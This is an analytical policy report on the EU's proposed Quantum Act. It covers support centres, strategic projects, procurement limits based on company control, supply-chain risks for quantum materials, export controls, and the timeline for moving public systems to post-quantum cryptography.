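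The most sensible division of labour would put the expensive equipment in the hubs and have the centres find companies that need it. Staff at a local centre know the national funding schemes, speak the language and can visit a factory to see whether a quantum sensor would be useful there. EuroHPC has experience with this model because it funds national competence centres for supercomputing in more than 30 countries. Adding quantum specialists to those offices would cost less than opening new ones, though the existing staff who help carmakers run crash simulations may know nothing about atomic sensors.

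Companies past this stage could apply for their market-ready projects to become "strategic projects", which would ease access to EU funding for expanding production. The status would be open to EU-controlled companies and to others that meet strict conditions. As the Parliament briefing described it, the option that the Commission eventually chose would also let strategic projects combine EU and national money. The two usually come with separate applications, timetables and reporting rules, and a company can lose a year fitting them together.

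The Commission's call for evidence also mentioned faster permits. Another EU law, the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, gives authorities 27 months to decide on a strategic mining project and 15 months for a processing plant. The Commission selects those projects after consulting a board of national governments. A quantum factory would be much smaller than a mine, but it may still need permits for construction, chemicals and a large electricity connection. A deadline would help an investor who has to keep paying staff while waiting for a decision.

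A board that includes companies and researchers, like the one DIGITALEUROPE proposed, could choose the projects. These members would understand the technology, but the industry is small, so most of the companies qualified to judge a project are the applicant's competitors, customers or suppliers. Whoever selects the projects will also have to decide what "ready for the market" means for products that have hardly any market yet. A strict test, such as signed orders, would exclude most quantum computer makers, while a loose one would admit so many projects that the status would no longer help any of them get ahead in the queue.

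BDI asked that the Act not add to the bureaucratic burden. A start-up with 15 employees cannot easily spare one of them for three months to fill in application forms, though the acceleration centres could take on some of that work.

### A sensor on its way to a customer

An invented company shows how these parts of the proposal would work together. A start-up in Ljubljana has built a magnetic sensor out of diamond. Certain flaws in the crystal glow more or less brightly depending on the magnetic field, so a camera can measure the field from their light. In the company's shielded laboratory, the sensor picks up the magnetic signal of a beating heart, about a millionth as strong as the Earth's field. A hospital wants to use the sensor to examine hearts without attaching electrodes, but in an ordinary ward, next to a lift that produces magnetic disturbances thousands of times stronger than the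 heart's signal.

The founders go to the Slovenian acceleration centre, which sends them to a hub with experience in magnetic measurements. Engineers there suggest two sensors, one close to the chest and one further away. The heart's signal fades quickly with distance, while the lift's signal is nearly the same at both sensors, so subtracting one reading from the other removes most of the disturbance. The Act would provide for the centre, the hub and its equipment. The start-up would still pay its own staff during six months of redesign, and the rules of future EU programmes would determine whether it also pays for the hub's time.

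Staff at a shared facility, who have nothing to gain from a good result, then test the sensor. They produce a known magnetic field with a calibrated coil, switch on motors nearby and record the weakest signal that the sensor can reliably detect. They repeat this for several weeks to see whether the readings drift. The hospital can then compare the sensor with other instruments, but it can't yet use it on patients, because EU law on medical devices requires clinical evidence and, for an instrument like this, a certificate from an independent inspection body. Both can take years to obtain, and the Act's test facilities would not replace them.

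Meanwhile, the company has been choosing the best diamonds by hand. On a pilot line, it makes a batch of 500 chips for €100,000. Only 100 work well enough, so each good chip costs €1,000. After changes to the process, 400 work and the cost per good chip falls to €250. Because the pilot line is shared, the company can make these improvements without building its own clean room. Since the Chips Joint Undertaking would remain responsible for chips, the company may need a separate application for this step, on a different timetable from the hub's.

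The start-up now wants to build a small €30 million factory and obtains strategic project status, which makes it easier to apply for EU money. If a grant covers €10 million, private investors or a bank have to provide the other €20 million. They will ask how many hospitals have placed an order, and if only one has, the status won't be enough to persuade them.

Europe is weak at that last step, according to the Commission's analysis. Diez reported that quantum sensors were already in use for measuring gravity and in medical imaging, but that the EU lacked industrial "anchor adopters" that use quantum technology in production. The hubs, tests and pilot lines would make the sensor better, cheaper and easier to trust, which should help it find buyers, but they would not give a hospital the budget to buy it. The Act also aims to help small companies reach public-sector customers. Those customers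 may matter more to this company than any of the technical support, since public bodies run a large share of Europe's hospitals.

### Could 27 centres make fragmentation worse?

Business Quarter's *Europe proposes Quantum Act and investment fund* (2026) presents the Act as a response to concerns about fragmented national investment. Requiring every country to have its own centre seems an odd way to address those concerns. DIGITALEUROPE had asked governments to build on their respective strengths to "avoid duplicating under-funded projects everywhere".

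Putting a support centre in every member state could leave each one with too little money. If the EU and its members had €54 million a year for the centres, an equal split would give each of the 27 countries €2 million. At €100,000 per person, that would pay for 20 engineers and leave nothing for equipment. Six larger centres would get €9 million each and could afford both. No one has set such a budget, but the trade-off exists at any realistic size. Specialists are also scarce, and 27 centres would compete for them with each other and with the companies they are supposed to help.

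There is still a good case for the centres. A company in Bulgaria is unlikely to approach a hub in Munich that it has never heard of, and if all the support goes to countries that are already strong, the others have little reason to join or pay. QuantERA made a similar case for including weaker research systems. A centre with five people who know whom to contact could be good value. The case is weaker if each centre wants its own quantum computer, and the requirement of "at least one" per country sets no maximum. Ministers also have more to gain politically from opening new buildings than from sending local companies abroad for help.

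The Commission's message on companies, by contrast, is that the quantum sector should consolidate. Officials called for this at a session in the European Parliament in September 2026, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Quantum Act européen*. Fewer, larger companies are compatible with many local advice centres only if the centres are willing to send a promising start-up to a partner or buyer in another country. A centre that depends on national funding and must show its ministry how many jobs it has created at home will be reluctant to do so.

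The centres contribute little to the fragmentation, most of which comes from national programmes with much more money and their own priorities. EuroHPC's method of buying computers is probably a better model for coordinating them than a general duty to align. A country that wants one of the machines has to agree on a plan with EuroHPC and pay its share, and the EU's contribution gives it a reason to accept common conditions. The same approach could work for test sites and pilot lines, although it favours countries that can afford their half. It also requires EU money, which the Act does not provide.

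## Who may sell quantum technology to public bodies, and how supply chains would be secured

Public bodies are among the main buyers of quantum computers in Europe, and the Act would limit which companies they may buy from. An exception for companies from partner countries makes an otherwise very strict limit much looser, but the Commission could still tighten it for components it considers critical.

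### The rule and its exception

The draft restricts tenders to "products, systems and services that are provided by Union controlled entities", according to a Reuters report quoted by Chu (2026) in *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Stanciuc explains that a company counts as EU-controlled only if no government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it, so having a factory or head office in Europe is not enough.

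The rule applies to public buyers, so a bank or a carmaker could still buy a quantum computer from anyone. *欧盟耍小心机* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), lists computers, simulators and medical imaging systems among the purchases covered. Because the passage mentions services, the rule would probably also cover a ministry that rents time on a quantum computer over the internet. The effect on medical imaging depends on how the Act defines quantum technology. The Commission's 2025 strategy counted MRI scanners, and if the Act did the same, the rule would affect routine purchases by public hospitals across Europe. It would affect very few if the definition were limited to newer devices, such as diamond sensors.

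Companies from outside the EU could also bid if their country has a reciprocal partnership with the EU or has joined the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement (GPA). GPA members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Japan, Canada and South Korea, open many of their public tenders to each other's companies. China applied to join in 2007 but is still not a member. An unnamed senior EU official quoted by 观察者网 said that companies from GPA countries would in principle be treated the same as EU-controlled ones.

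Press accounts of the rule differ mainly in emphasis. Stanciuc writes that public bodies may buy only from EU-controlled companies, then mentions one exception, for partners the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. GeekRadar, which relies on the Commission's FAQ, says that eligibility would depend "in part" on control and also on international commitments. These accounts are compatible because the control test comes first and the agreements then make more companies eligible. The main suppliers the Act excludes are Chinese, but a reader who overlooks the exception would conclude that it excludes IBM and Google.

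European public buyers can already turn Chinese bidders away. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Turkish builder Kolin that companies from countries without a procurement agreement have no right to equal treatment in EU tenders. Each buyer may decide whether to admit them, but the Act would remove that choice for quantum technology.

The GPA also guarantees only partial access. It covers only the public bodies that each member has listed, and only purchases above a certain value, about €140,000 for goods bought by central governments. A buyer that commissions a prototype under a research contract can skip the open tender, and many of today's quantum computers are close to prototypes. Governments can also depart from the agreement's rules for purchases indispensable for national security. The EU official said that quantum technology is relevant to security and that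 the EU could restrict individual tenders where there were doubts. An American company could therefore be eligible in general and still lose access to some of the most valuable early contracts.

Eligible companies would still have to compete. According to GeekRadar, buyers would have to consider whether a system works with other equipment, and whether the supplier can deliver it and support it throughout its lifetime. That could favour a company with technicians nearby, whoever owns it.

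### Four companies and the control test

Other EU laws, including the one that set up the European Defence Fund, define control as the ability to exercise a "decisive influence" on a company, directly or through other companies. If the Quantum Act uses the term in the same way, the size of a foreign stake in a company won't be enough to determine whether it is under foreign control.

Suppose an American fund owns 24 per cent of a Danish start-up and appoints one of its seven directors. The founders and European investors make the decisions, so the start-up passes. If the fund had the same stake but could veto the annual budget, the business plan and the choice of chief executive, the start-up could fail. Under EU merger law, vetoes like these can amount to control even though the fund cannot push anything through alone. A veto over winding up the company or issuing new shares is normal protection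 for a small investor and usually wouldn't count as control. The outcome is less clear if five American funds together own 60 per cent but have no agreement to vote together.

As Stanciuc points out, the European subsidiary of an American group would fail the control test even if it built everything in the EU. But the US belongs to the GPA, so the subsidiary could use the exception. In 2025, IBM opened a quantum computer in San Sebastián under an agreement with the Basque government. IBM could probably bid for a similar contract under the Act, unless security concerns led to a restriction. The subsidiary of a group from mainland China would fail the test and could not use the exception. However, Hong Kong belongs to the GPA separately from the rest of China, so a mainland group could bid through a company there if the exception depended only on where a bidder is registered.

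A British or Swiss supplier would fail the control test but qualify through the exception, because both countries belong to the GPA and have further procurement agreements with the EU. In 2025 the American company IonQ took control of Oxford Ionics, a British maker of quantum computers, and ID Quantique, a Swiss specialist in quantum communication. Both would be eligible whether the EU looked at their own country or their owner's, but a defence ministry that excluded American-controlled suppliers from a sensitive tender would exclude them too.

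British organisations have faced exclusion from European quantum programmes before. ITPro's *UK could be locked out of EU quantum research* reported that a 2021 draft would have limited some EU research calls to participants from the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. France backed the plan, while around 19 member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, expressed concern. Those calls offered research grants, which the GPA does not cover, so British companies would be in a stronger position in public tenders.

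The French company Pasqal is the hardest case. It merged with an American investment vehicle and listed on the Nasdaq in August 2026, and 观察者网 reports that a month later it was no longer part of a French national defence project. A foreign listing does not by itself put a company under foreign control. Pasqal could still pass if its largest shareholders are French and thousands of Americans each own only a few shares. It could fail if the merger gave an American shareholder enough votes or board seats, or if it now has an American parent company.

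Even then, Pasqal could bid for most public contracts, as IBM could, but it would lose its privileges as a European company. It would have to meet extra conditions to lead a strategic project, and it could not supply components that the Commission had reserved for EU-controlled companies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has co-funded two of Pasqal's machines, so the EU might end up treating a company it helped to build as a foreign one.

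### Subcontractors, imported parts and critical components

According to Stanciuc, the control rule extends to subcontractors, so a German manufacturer could not win a contract and then hand the maintenance to a Chinese-controlled company. GeekRadar reports that a single imported part would not decide whether a whole bid qualifies. Both can be true if the Act distinguishes companies that carry out part of the contract from companies that sell the manufacturer a standard part. Some suppliers do both; for example, a company might deliver the electronics that control the qubits and then spend three weeks at the site adjusting them.

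Critical components would face a stricter rule. The Commission could require certain ones to come only from EU-controlled suppliers, and a bid could then be disqualified for including one from any other supplier. Neither Stanciuc nor GeekRadar lists these components or gives the exact conditions for restricting one. A restriction would presumably follow an assessment, since Xinhua reports that the EU would identify critical suppliers and components under the Act.

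If companies from GPA countries could still supply a restricted component, the power would mostly affect Chinese parts. Otherwise, it could force European manufacturers to replace American and Japanese parts they use today. Manufacturers would also need time to adapt. Changing the amplifiers in a quantum computer, for example, requires recalibrating the machine and measuring its error rates again, and the new part may be worse.

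### What Europe buys and what others buy from Europe

European companies are strong in lasers, control electronics and refrigeration, although the Commission has complained about Europe's reliance on foreign supplies of all three. Dugo and Sisto (2026), in *Europe’s quantum edge depends on staying connected*, note that the American company Rigetti cools its chips with refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland, and that TOPTICA Photonics in Germany makes precision lasers for controlling atoms. In 2025, the US Department of Energy launched a partnership with the Dutch company Qblox on an open-source platform for controlling quantum devices, according to the German Marshall Fund (2026).

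A likely explanation is that many of the dependencies sit further down the supply chain; Europe can make the refrigerator, for example, but not the gas inside it. According to *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish research funder, told a conference in Dublin on 30 November 2026 that several quantum materials are not produced in Europe at all. She wanted the EU to pay more attention to them. Their sources are varied, as a few examples show.

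| Material | Use in quantum technology | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 | Cools superconducting qubits | Mostly the decay of tritium from nuclear programmes, especially in the US and Russia |
| Silicon-28 | Gives electron-spin qubits a magnetically quiet surrounding | Russia supplied much of it for early research; producers elsewhere are starting up |
| Gallium | Goes into the laser diodes that control atoms | China produces nearly all newly refined gallium |
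| Synthetic diamond | Forms the sensitive part of some magnetic sensors | A few specialists, among them the British-based Element Six |

The control test does little to secure the supply of these materials. A German-owned laser maker would pass it and still depend on Chinese gallium. If China stopped exporting gallium, public buyers would be no better off for having bought from a European company.

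Dugo and Sisto, of the Brussels think tank ECIPE, suggest that Europe should control a technology directly when three conditions hold: a potential adversary can cut off the supply, alternatives are slow or expensive to find, and the damage would be severe. They think few dependencies meet all three. British diamond fails the first condition. Gallium meets it, and new refineries take years to build, but the quantum industry needs so little that a stockpile could keep it going in the meantime. Helium-3 is a stronger candidate, because nobody can quickly make more of it and most superconducting quantum computers need it. But the US is a major source, so a supply agreement might be more useful than trying to produce it in Europe.

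### Finding the weak points

Companies usually know their direct suppliers but often not the companies those suppliers buy from. Suppose a Polish manufacturer buys lasers from three European companies so that it can keep working if one of them fails. If each has a 5 per cent chance of stopping deliveries in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three stop is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if all three buy their diodes from the same factory in Asia, and stop only when it does, the chance is one in 20. The manufacturer cannot tell from its own invoices that its suppliers share a diode factory.

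Mapping suppliers and components at EU level could reveal where manufacturers depend on the same source. A public body would ask manufacturers where they buy their parts, ask those suppliers the same question, and combine the answers. It could then monitor the weakest points for signs of trouble, such as longer delivery times, falling stocks or a change of owner.

Companies may be reluctant to take part. Their supplier lists are trade secrets, and a complete map of Europe's weak points would be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them. The work could also be a burden. *European Commission launches a call for evidence on the impact assessment* (2025), a post on the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech blog, singled out the monitoring framework as likely to interest companies already struggling with EU digital laws and assessments. A start-up that buys 400 different parts would need weeks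 to trace them all. It would be more sensible to begin with the few dozen parts that have only one or two known makers, and to ask companies the same questions across the EU.

### Foreign investors and exports

Europe can also lose a supplier when a foreign company buys it. EU governments can examine such purchases and block them on security grounds, but their rules differ. In December 2025, Parliament and the Council agreed on a reform that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in the most sensitive areas, including quantum technology. The supply-chain map could help officials recognise when the sale of a small company matters, for example by showing that a Dutch company with 12 employees makes an amplifier used in half of Europe's quantum computers. But a company whose sale is blocked doesn't get the buyer's money, and it may fail if no European investor steps in.

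In 2025, the EU added quantum computers and some of their cooling equipment and electronics to its list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and require an export licence. A general licence, EU001, covers most sales of dual-use goods to a few close partners, such as the US, Japan and the UK, so companies don't have to apply for each sale. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the industry group QuIC wants faster licensing and would like EU001 to cover South Korea. Ivezic notes that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take, so it is hard to say how serious the delays are.

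According to Wired-Gov's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, American controls on exports to China disrupted Chinese work on quantum hardware but also pushed laboratories and start-ups to develop replacements with domestic suppliers. If the EU similarly makes it hard for Chinese customers to buy from Bluefors and TOPTICA, it may slow China's military research for a few years but also help create competitors to both companies that later sell to the rest of the world.

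### The dispute over European preference

One of the two main arguments for the procurement rule is that public orders help companies grow. A €10 million order for a quantum computer brings in revenue without the founders giving up any shares, and it gives other customers a working machine to inspect. Tar reported that Commission official Thomas Skordas said in September 2026 that the Act was meant to help companies scale up through procurement. France and Germany had listed public procurement among seven priorities for the Act, according to MLex's *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany*.

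The other argument is security. Manufacturers often maintain quantum computers remotely, which can let them see what customers run. A supplier could also withhold updates or spare parts during a political conflict. A sensor that lets a ship navigate without satellites is useful to any navy, so a foreign supplier might learn a good deal from how a European navy uses it.

The security argument is the stronger of the two for the rule as it stands. Chinese companies sell few quantum computers to European public bodies, so excluding them would free up few orders. European companies would still have to compete with IBM, IonQ and other American suppliers, which have more money. Excluding the Americans too would create more demand for European products, but it would breach the EU's commitments under the GPA wherever the security exception did not apply, and the US could respond by excluding companies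 such as Qblox.

In March 2026, a leaked draft of the Industrial Accelerator Act, a separate law to favour European industry, reportedly dropped quantum computing from the technologies that companies must produce in Europe to qualify for public money and contracts. The Quantum Insider's *Leaked Draft Reportedly Shows Quantum Among Technologies Removed From EU Industrial Policy* (2026) attributes the draft's changes to divisions among member states over protectionism. Eight months later, the Quantum Act again covered quantum technology, this time with a rule about who controls the seller. The Industrial Accelerator Act has a similar rule for its own sectors but exempts countries whose agreements with the EU guarantee access to public tenders, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Proposes Buy European, Invest European Rules*.

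Another proposal could strengthen the preference. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the EU's three main procurement directives, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. It includes "European preference" criteria and would require buyers to consider factors such as security when comparing bids, according to Xinhua's *China urges EU to revise discriminatory clauses in public procurement act proposal* (2026). If both laws pass, the Quantum Act could allow an American company to bid, but the company might still lose to a European one that scores better on the procurement law's criteria.

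In Dublin, Cécile Perrault of QuIC called the Quantum Act "great" but objected to the restrictions on critical components. For manufacturers, such restrictions could make supply less secure. If three companies make a suitable amplifier and only one is EU-controlled, a restriction would give that company a monopoly on amplifiers for public orders. It could raise its price, and if its factory burned down, nobody could deliver. The Commission's assurance about single imported parts addresses this risk only for components that the Commission leaves unrestricted.

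Oddershede, who also raised the lack of European materials, said that the EU's borders were becoming "a bit too tight" for the partners and chips it still needs. Dugo and Sisto's data support her: 57 per cent of industry collaborations involving EU organisations include a partner outside the Union, and almost half of those links are with the US. They propose different precautions for different parts of a quantum computer. Software should let users move their programs to another provider, and public buyers should favour electronics that someone else can service if the supplier disappears. Europe should invest in making processors where it already has an industry to build on, and secure the rest through agreements with trusted partners. These measures would protect buyers from unreliable suppliers of any nationality, whereas the control test would not protect them if a European supplier went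 bankrupt.

The Commission's side denies wanting to close the market. A second EU official told reporters that technological sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency and that interdependence will last for a long time, according to 观察者网. The exception for GPA countries supports that claim, but it does less to address Oddershede's point about materials, because permission to buy from partners does not help if they have no supply either.

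The harshest criticism comes from China, mostly through state media. Huo Jianguo, a vice chairperson of the China Society for World Trade Organization Studies, told the Global Times that the exclusion was "outright discrimination" and would hold back Europe's progress. In the same article, Guo Guoping, a director at a quantum research centre in Anhui, says that Chinese equipment performs well for its price. Guo also co-founded the quantum computer maker Origin Quantum, so he has a commercial interest. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU was more measured. It accepted that Europe needs to build an industry and secure its supplies, but warned that closed technological blocs would make innovation more expensive. It also pointed out that the restriction covers only certain public purchases and that lawmakers can still change it.

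On 17 September, before the Quantum Act existed, China's Ministry of Commerce asked the EU to follow WTO rules and remove discriminatory clauses from the Public Procurement Act and other proposals.

The rule does discriminate in the ordinary sense, because it treats companies differently according to who controls them, but the legal complaint is weak. General WTO rules on trade in goods exempt government purchases from the duty to treat foreign products equally, and China has not joined the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), which would give its companies access. China's own procurement law tells public bodies to buy domestic goods, with some exceptions. The EU official's explanation is essentially the same, that companies from countries outside the GPA do not get the treatment that its members get. The chamber's warning about costs is harder to dismiss, and it would be stronger if Chinese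 quantum computers became clearly better or cheaper than those from Europe and its partners.

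## Moving public systems to post-quantum cryptography

The Act's rules on encryption would affect many more public bodies than the limits on suppliers, because few public bodies buy quantum machines and the encryption rules would reach them through the ordinary software and equipment they buy.

### What a quantum computer could break

When an official logs in to a government website, the browser and the server have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. Public-key cryptography makes this possible by using pairs of keys, one public and one private. Working out the private key from the public one would take an ordinary computer far too long. In RSA, one of the most common methods, the public key usually contains a number of about 617 digits, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who found the primes could calculate the private key. Digital signatures rely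 on similar pairs of keys, so an attacker who could do this could also sign documents and software updates in a ministry's name.

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find a number's prime factors by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For a number of 617 digits, the pattern is normally far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer could work on all the steps in combination and make the wrong pattern lengths cancel out. A version of the method also works against elliptic-curve cryptography, which *Securing Europe’s digital future*, an overview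 by the law firm CMS, lists alongside RSA as exposed.

Once two computers have agreed on a secret key, they normally switch to symmetric encryption, such as AES, which uses that key to both encrypt and decrypt data. Shor's algorithm does not work against AES, and the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, too many to be practical. A ministry can therefore keep AES for its archive but has to change how its computers agree on keys and check signatures.

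Attackers can collect encrypted data before a quantum computer exists that can decrypt it. Loupia (2026), in *L'informatique quantique va-t-elle rendre obsolète toute la cryptographie actuelle des PME ?*, reports that hackers are already storing data from several sectors for this purpose. Suppose a ministry sends a diplomatic paper in 2027 that has to stay secret for 25 years, and a spy agency copies the encrypted traffic. If a suitable quantum computer appears in 2037, the agency can read the paper 15 years too early. Switching to post-quantum encryption in 2030 would protect new messages but not the copy.

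Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to forge a signature today. But a traffic controller or an identity card reader from 2028 may still be running in 2040. If it accepts only the old kind of signature on its updates, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge one and install malicious software.

### How large a machine it would take

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit (617-digit) RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney, a researcher at Google, lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. He assumed no better hardware than in 2019, with about one error in a thousand operations. The reduction in qubits came from better methods for doing the calculation and storing idle qubits.

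The estimates fell further in 2026. The start-up Iceberg Quantum estimated that breaking RSA would take fewer than 100,000 qubits. Its estimate relies on error-correcting codes that need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a chip. In March, a group including researchers from Caltech calculated that a machine of about 26,000 neutral atoms could break a common elliptic-curve key in a few days. Breaking RSA would take that machine ten to a hundred times longer.

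Existing machines have far fewer than 26,000 qubits. The first two that EuroHPC opened have 20 and 24, and IBM's Condor chip of 2023 has 1,121. A Caltech team came closer in 2025 by holding 6,100 atoms in a single array, but it did not run a long calculation on them. An attack would take millions or billions of operations with error correction working throughout, and nobody has publicly shown anything like that.

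The dates are therefore uncertain. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, surveys experts on the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cryptographie post-quantique*, a page promoting a security company's white paper, the estimated chance rose from about 34 per cent in 2024 to nearly 49 per cent in 2025. Both figures use the optimistic reading of the experts' answers. On the cautious reading, the chance was still below a third in 2025, but even that is a high risk for systems that take ten years to replace.

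### New mathematics or new hardware

Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring with problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. One such problem is to find several hundred secret numbers from several hundred equations in the public key. Each equation combines the secret numbers but is off by a small random amount. A computer could solve the exact equations in an instant, but the errors make every known method far too slow.

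The American standards body NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. The new algorithms run on ordinary laptops and servers, and can often be installed with a software update. A typical public key for agreeing on a secret grows from 32 bytes to 1,184, and a typical signature from 64 bytes to 3,309. The increase hardly affects a web server, but it may be too much for a smart card with little memory.

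Quantum key distribution, the method behind EuroQCI, uses physics to protect encryption keys. It needs photon sources and detectors at both ends, so it might connect two ministries but not 10,000 employees' laptops. It also does not sign documents, and the ministries would still need another method to confirm each other's identity. In January 2024, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish cybersecurity authorities concluded that it suits only niche uses for now and that post-quantum cryptography should come first.

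The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, has recommended a toolbox to help organisations adopt post-quantum cryptography, as well as city and cross-border networks for quantum key distribution. It also proposed making "quantum-safe" a requirement in public procurement, which is close to what the Commission has now done.

### What the EU already had

In April 2024, the European Commission recommended that member states draw up a common plan for moving public administrations and other critical infrastructure to post-quantum cryptography, but EU recommendations are not binding. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which national cybersecurity authorities work with the Commission, responded with the roadmap in the Commission's *A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025).

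Under the roadmap, all member states should start the transition by the end of 2026, and critical infrastructure should switch as soon as possible, by the end of 2030 at the latest, according to the European Commission. Encryption Consulting's *EU Defines Clear Roadmap for Post Quantum Cryptography Transition by 2035* explains that the 2030 date is for high-risk systems and that medium- and low-risk systems have until 2035. A system that handles long-lived secrets is a typical high-risk case. Sorting systems by risk makes sense, since a ministry that tried to replace everything at once would probably assign its scarce specialists to the easiest systems.

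Some governments have added their own dates. Ivezic's *Germany PQC Guideline* (2026) reports that Germany has a guideline for public bodies and companies, with an inventory in 2026 and further steps for 2030 and 2035. France is putting pressure on suppliers. From 2027, its cybersecurity agency ANSSI will no longer certify security products that lack post-quantum encryption, according to Clubic's *Face à la menace quantique, l'ANSSI renforce ses exigences de certification* (2026).

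In January 2026, before the Quantum Act, the Commission also proposed an amendment to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, that would legally require every member state to adopt a policy on post-quantum cryptography. *The EU Just Proposed Including Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) in NIS2* (2026) calls this a fundamental change in how EU law treats the quantum risk. That seems too strong, because a government could meet the requirement by adopting a policy without carrying it out.

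### What the Act would add

According to GeekRadar, the Quantum Act would oblige public administrations covered by NIS2 to require post-quantum cryptography in certain digital purchases. The rule would apply to procurement procedures started six months or more after the Act enters into force. If no suitable product exists, the Commission expects the administration to document a plan for migrating later. Netzwoche's *EU-Kommission legt Gesetz zur Förderung der Quantenindustrie vor* (2026) likewise describes the rule as limited to certain IT purchases by authorities under NIS2.

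NIS2 covers central government, as each country defines it, and regional authorities whose failure could seriously disrupt important services. Member states can decide whether to include local government. The directive excludes parliaments, courts and central banks from its definition of public administration, and it does not apply to bodies that work mainly in defence, national security or law enforcement. A finance ministry would therefore have to follow the Act's purchasing rule, but a town hall's obligation would depend on its country. A public hospital can fall under NIS2 as a healthcare provider, but a rule that applies only to public administrations would probably not cover it, even though patient records must stay secret for decades.

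The rule would also not apply to existing systems until someone replaces them or buys a new version. For those systems, the roadmap's 2030 and 2035 dates still matter most. According to the introduction to the statements by Kettemann and colleagues, the draft also sets deadlines for member states to adapt their quantum infrastructure and security. Kettemann welcomed that the Commission recognises the switch to post-quantum cryptography as a strategic task.

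The United States is making a similar move earlier, for a narrower group of buyers. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for its national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *L'Agence US de sécurité nationale (NSA) exhorte les propriétaires et les exploitants*.

### One ministry and its document system

Suppose an interior ministry covered by NIS2 wants a new system for drafting, signing and archiving documents. The example assumes that the Act enters into force on 1 July 2028, about 19 months after the proposal, roughly as long as the EU's Chips Act took. It also assumes that the system falls within the rule and that a procurement procedure starts when the ministry publishes its tender.

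| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 (assumed) | The Act enters into force |
| 1 January 2029 | The duty begins to apply to new procedures |
| 15 January 2029 | The ministry publishes its tender and has to require post-quantum cryptography |
| November 2029 | After ten months of bids and checks, it signs a contract |
| February 2031 | After 15 months of installation and testing, staff start using the system |
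| February 2041 | The contract ends |

Three companies bid. All can already protect the connection between an employee's browser and the server, since major browsers support post-quantum key agreement, but none can offer post-quantum signatures on the smart cards that staff use to sign documents. The ministry buys one of the systems and writes a migration plan for the cards.

How much protection this gives depends on the plan. A weak plan would only commit the ministry to upgrading when products become available. A better one would name the cards and card readers affected, set a date for checking the market again, and require the supplier by contract to install the upgrade at an agreed price. GeekRadar similarly says that a future tender should specify who is responsible for delivering the upgrade. Without such a clause, the ministry would have to negotiate the upgrade with a supplier it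 can no longer easily leave.

If the ministry published its tender four weeks earlier, in December 2028, it would avoid the duty and could run a system with old encryption until early 2041, well past the roadmap's final date of 2035. Even with the January tender, staff would start using the new system in February 2031, so a high-risk system would miss the 2030 target by more than a month. If the Act took as long as the AI Act to enter into force, the duty would begin around September 2030, less than four months before that target. The purchasing rule can help ministries meet the 2035 date, but those that want to meet the 2030 target have to start before the law requires it.

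### Whether the dates are realistic

The duty to ask for post-quantum products looks feasible for common software and network equipment, although six months is short for a public buyer. The draft has been public since November 2026, and by January 2029 suppliers would have faced the French certification rule and the American purchasing rule for about two years. A company that sells a secure router to the French state is unlikely to develop a separate, weaker version for Portugal.

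Replacing the cryptography in systems that administrations already own will be harder, because it is inside email, door locks, backup tapes, printers and programs whose developers retired long ago. A ministry with 300 applications that examines two a week would need almost three years just to list where it uses the old methods. For this reason, Germany's guideline starts with an inventory.

CEPS (2025) welcomed the roadmap's attention to long-lived devices and public-key infrastructures, two cases where migration is especially slow. A public-key infrastructure is the system of certificates that computers use to verify each other's identity. An administration can't replace all the certificates at once, because devices that can't process the new ones would lose their connection. It has to run both kinds until the last old device is gone, then switch off the old kind so that attackers can't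 keep using it.

In early December 2026, the American National Security Agency (NSA) and eight large technology companies urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster after researchers disclosed findings that affect some cryptographic systems. The NSA was particularly concerned about long-lived devices and hardware that is difficult to update, according to Le Monde Informatique's *La NSA et huit géants de la tech pressent les entreprises* (2026).

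Artificial intelligence produced those findings, which add a second reason for haste that does not depend on quantum computers. Claessens's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026) reports that the Commission said it shared the concerns and wants to speed up the Quantum Act, and that the German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines. ANSSI saw no immediate operational threat and kept the end of 2030 as its target for sensitive systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026). An earlier target would do little for a ministry that has not finished its inventory. Telefónica, which runs networks and would have to do much of this work, argues in its *EU post-quantum cryptography roadmap* that organisations need detailed guidance on deployment as well as dates.

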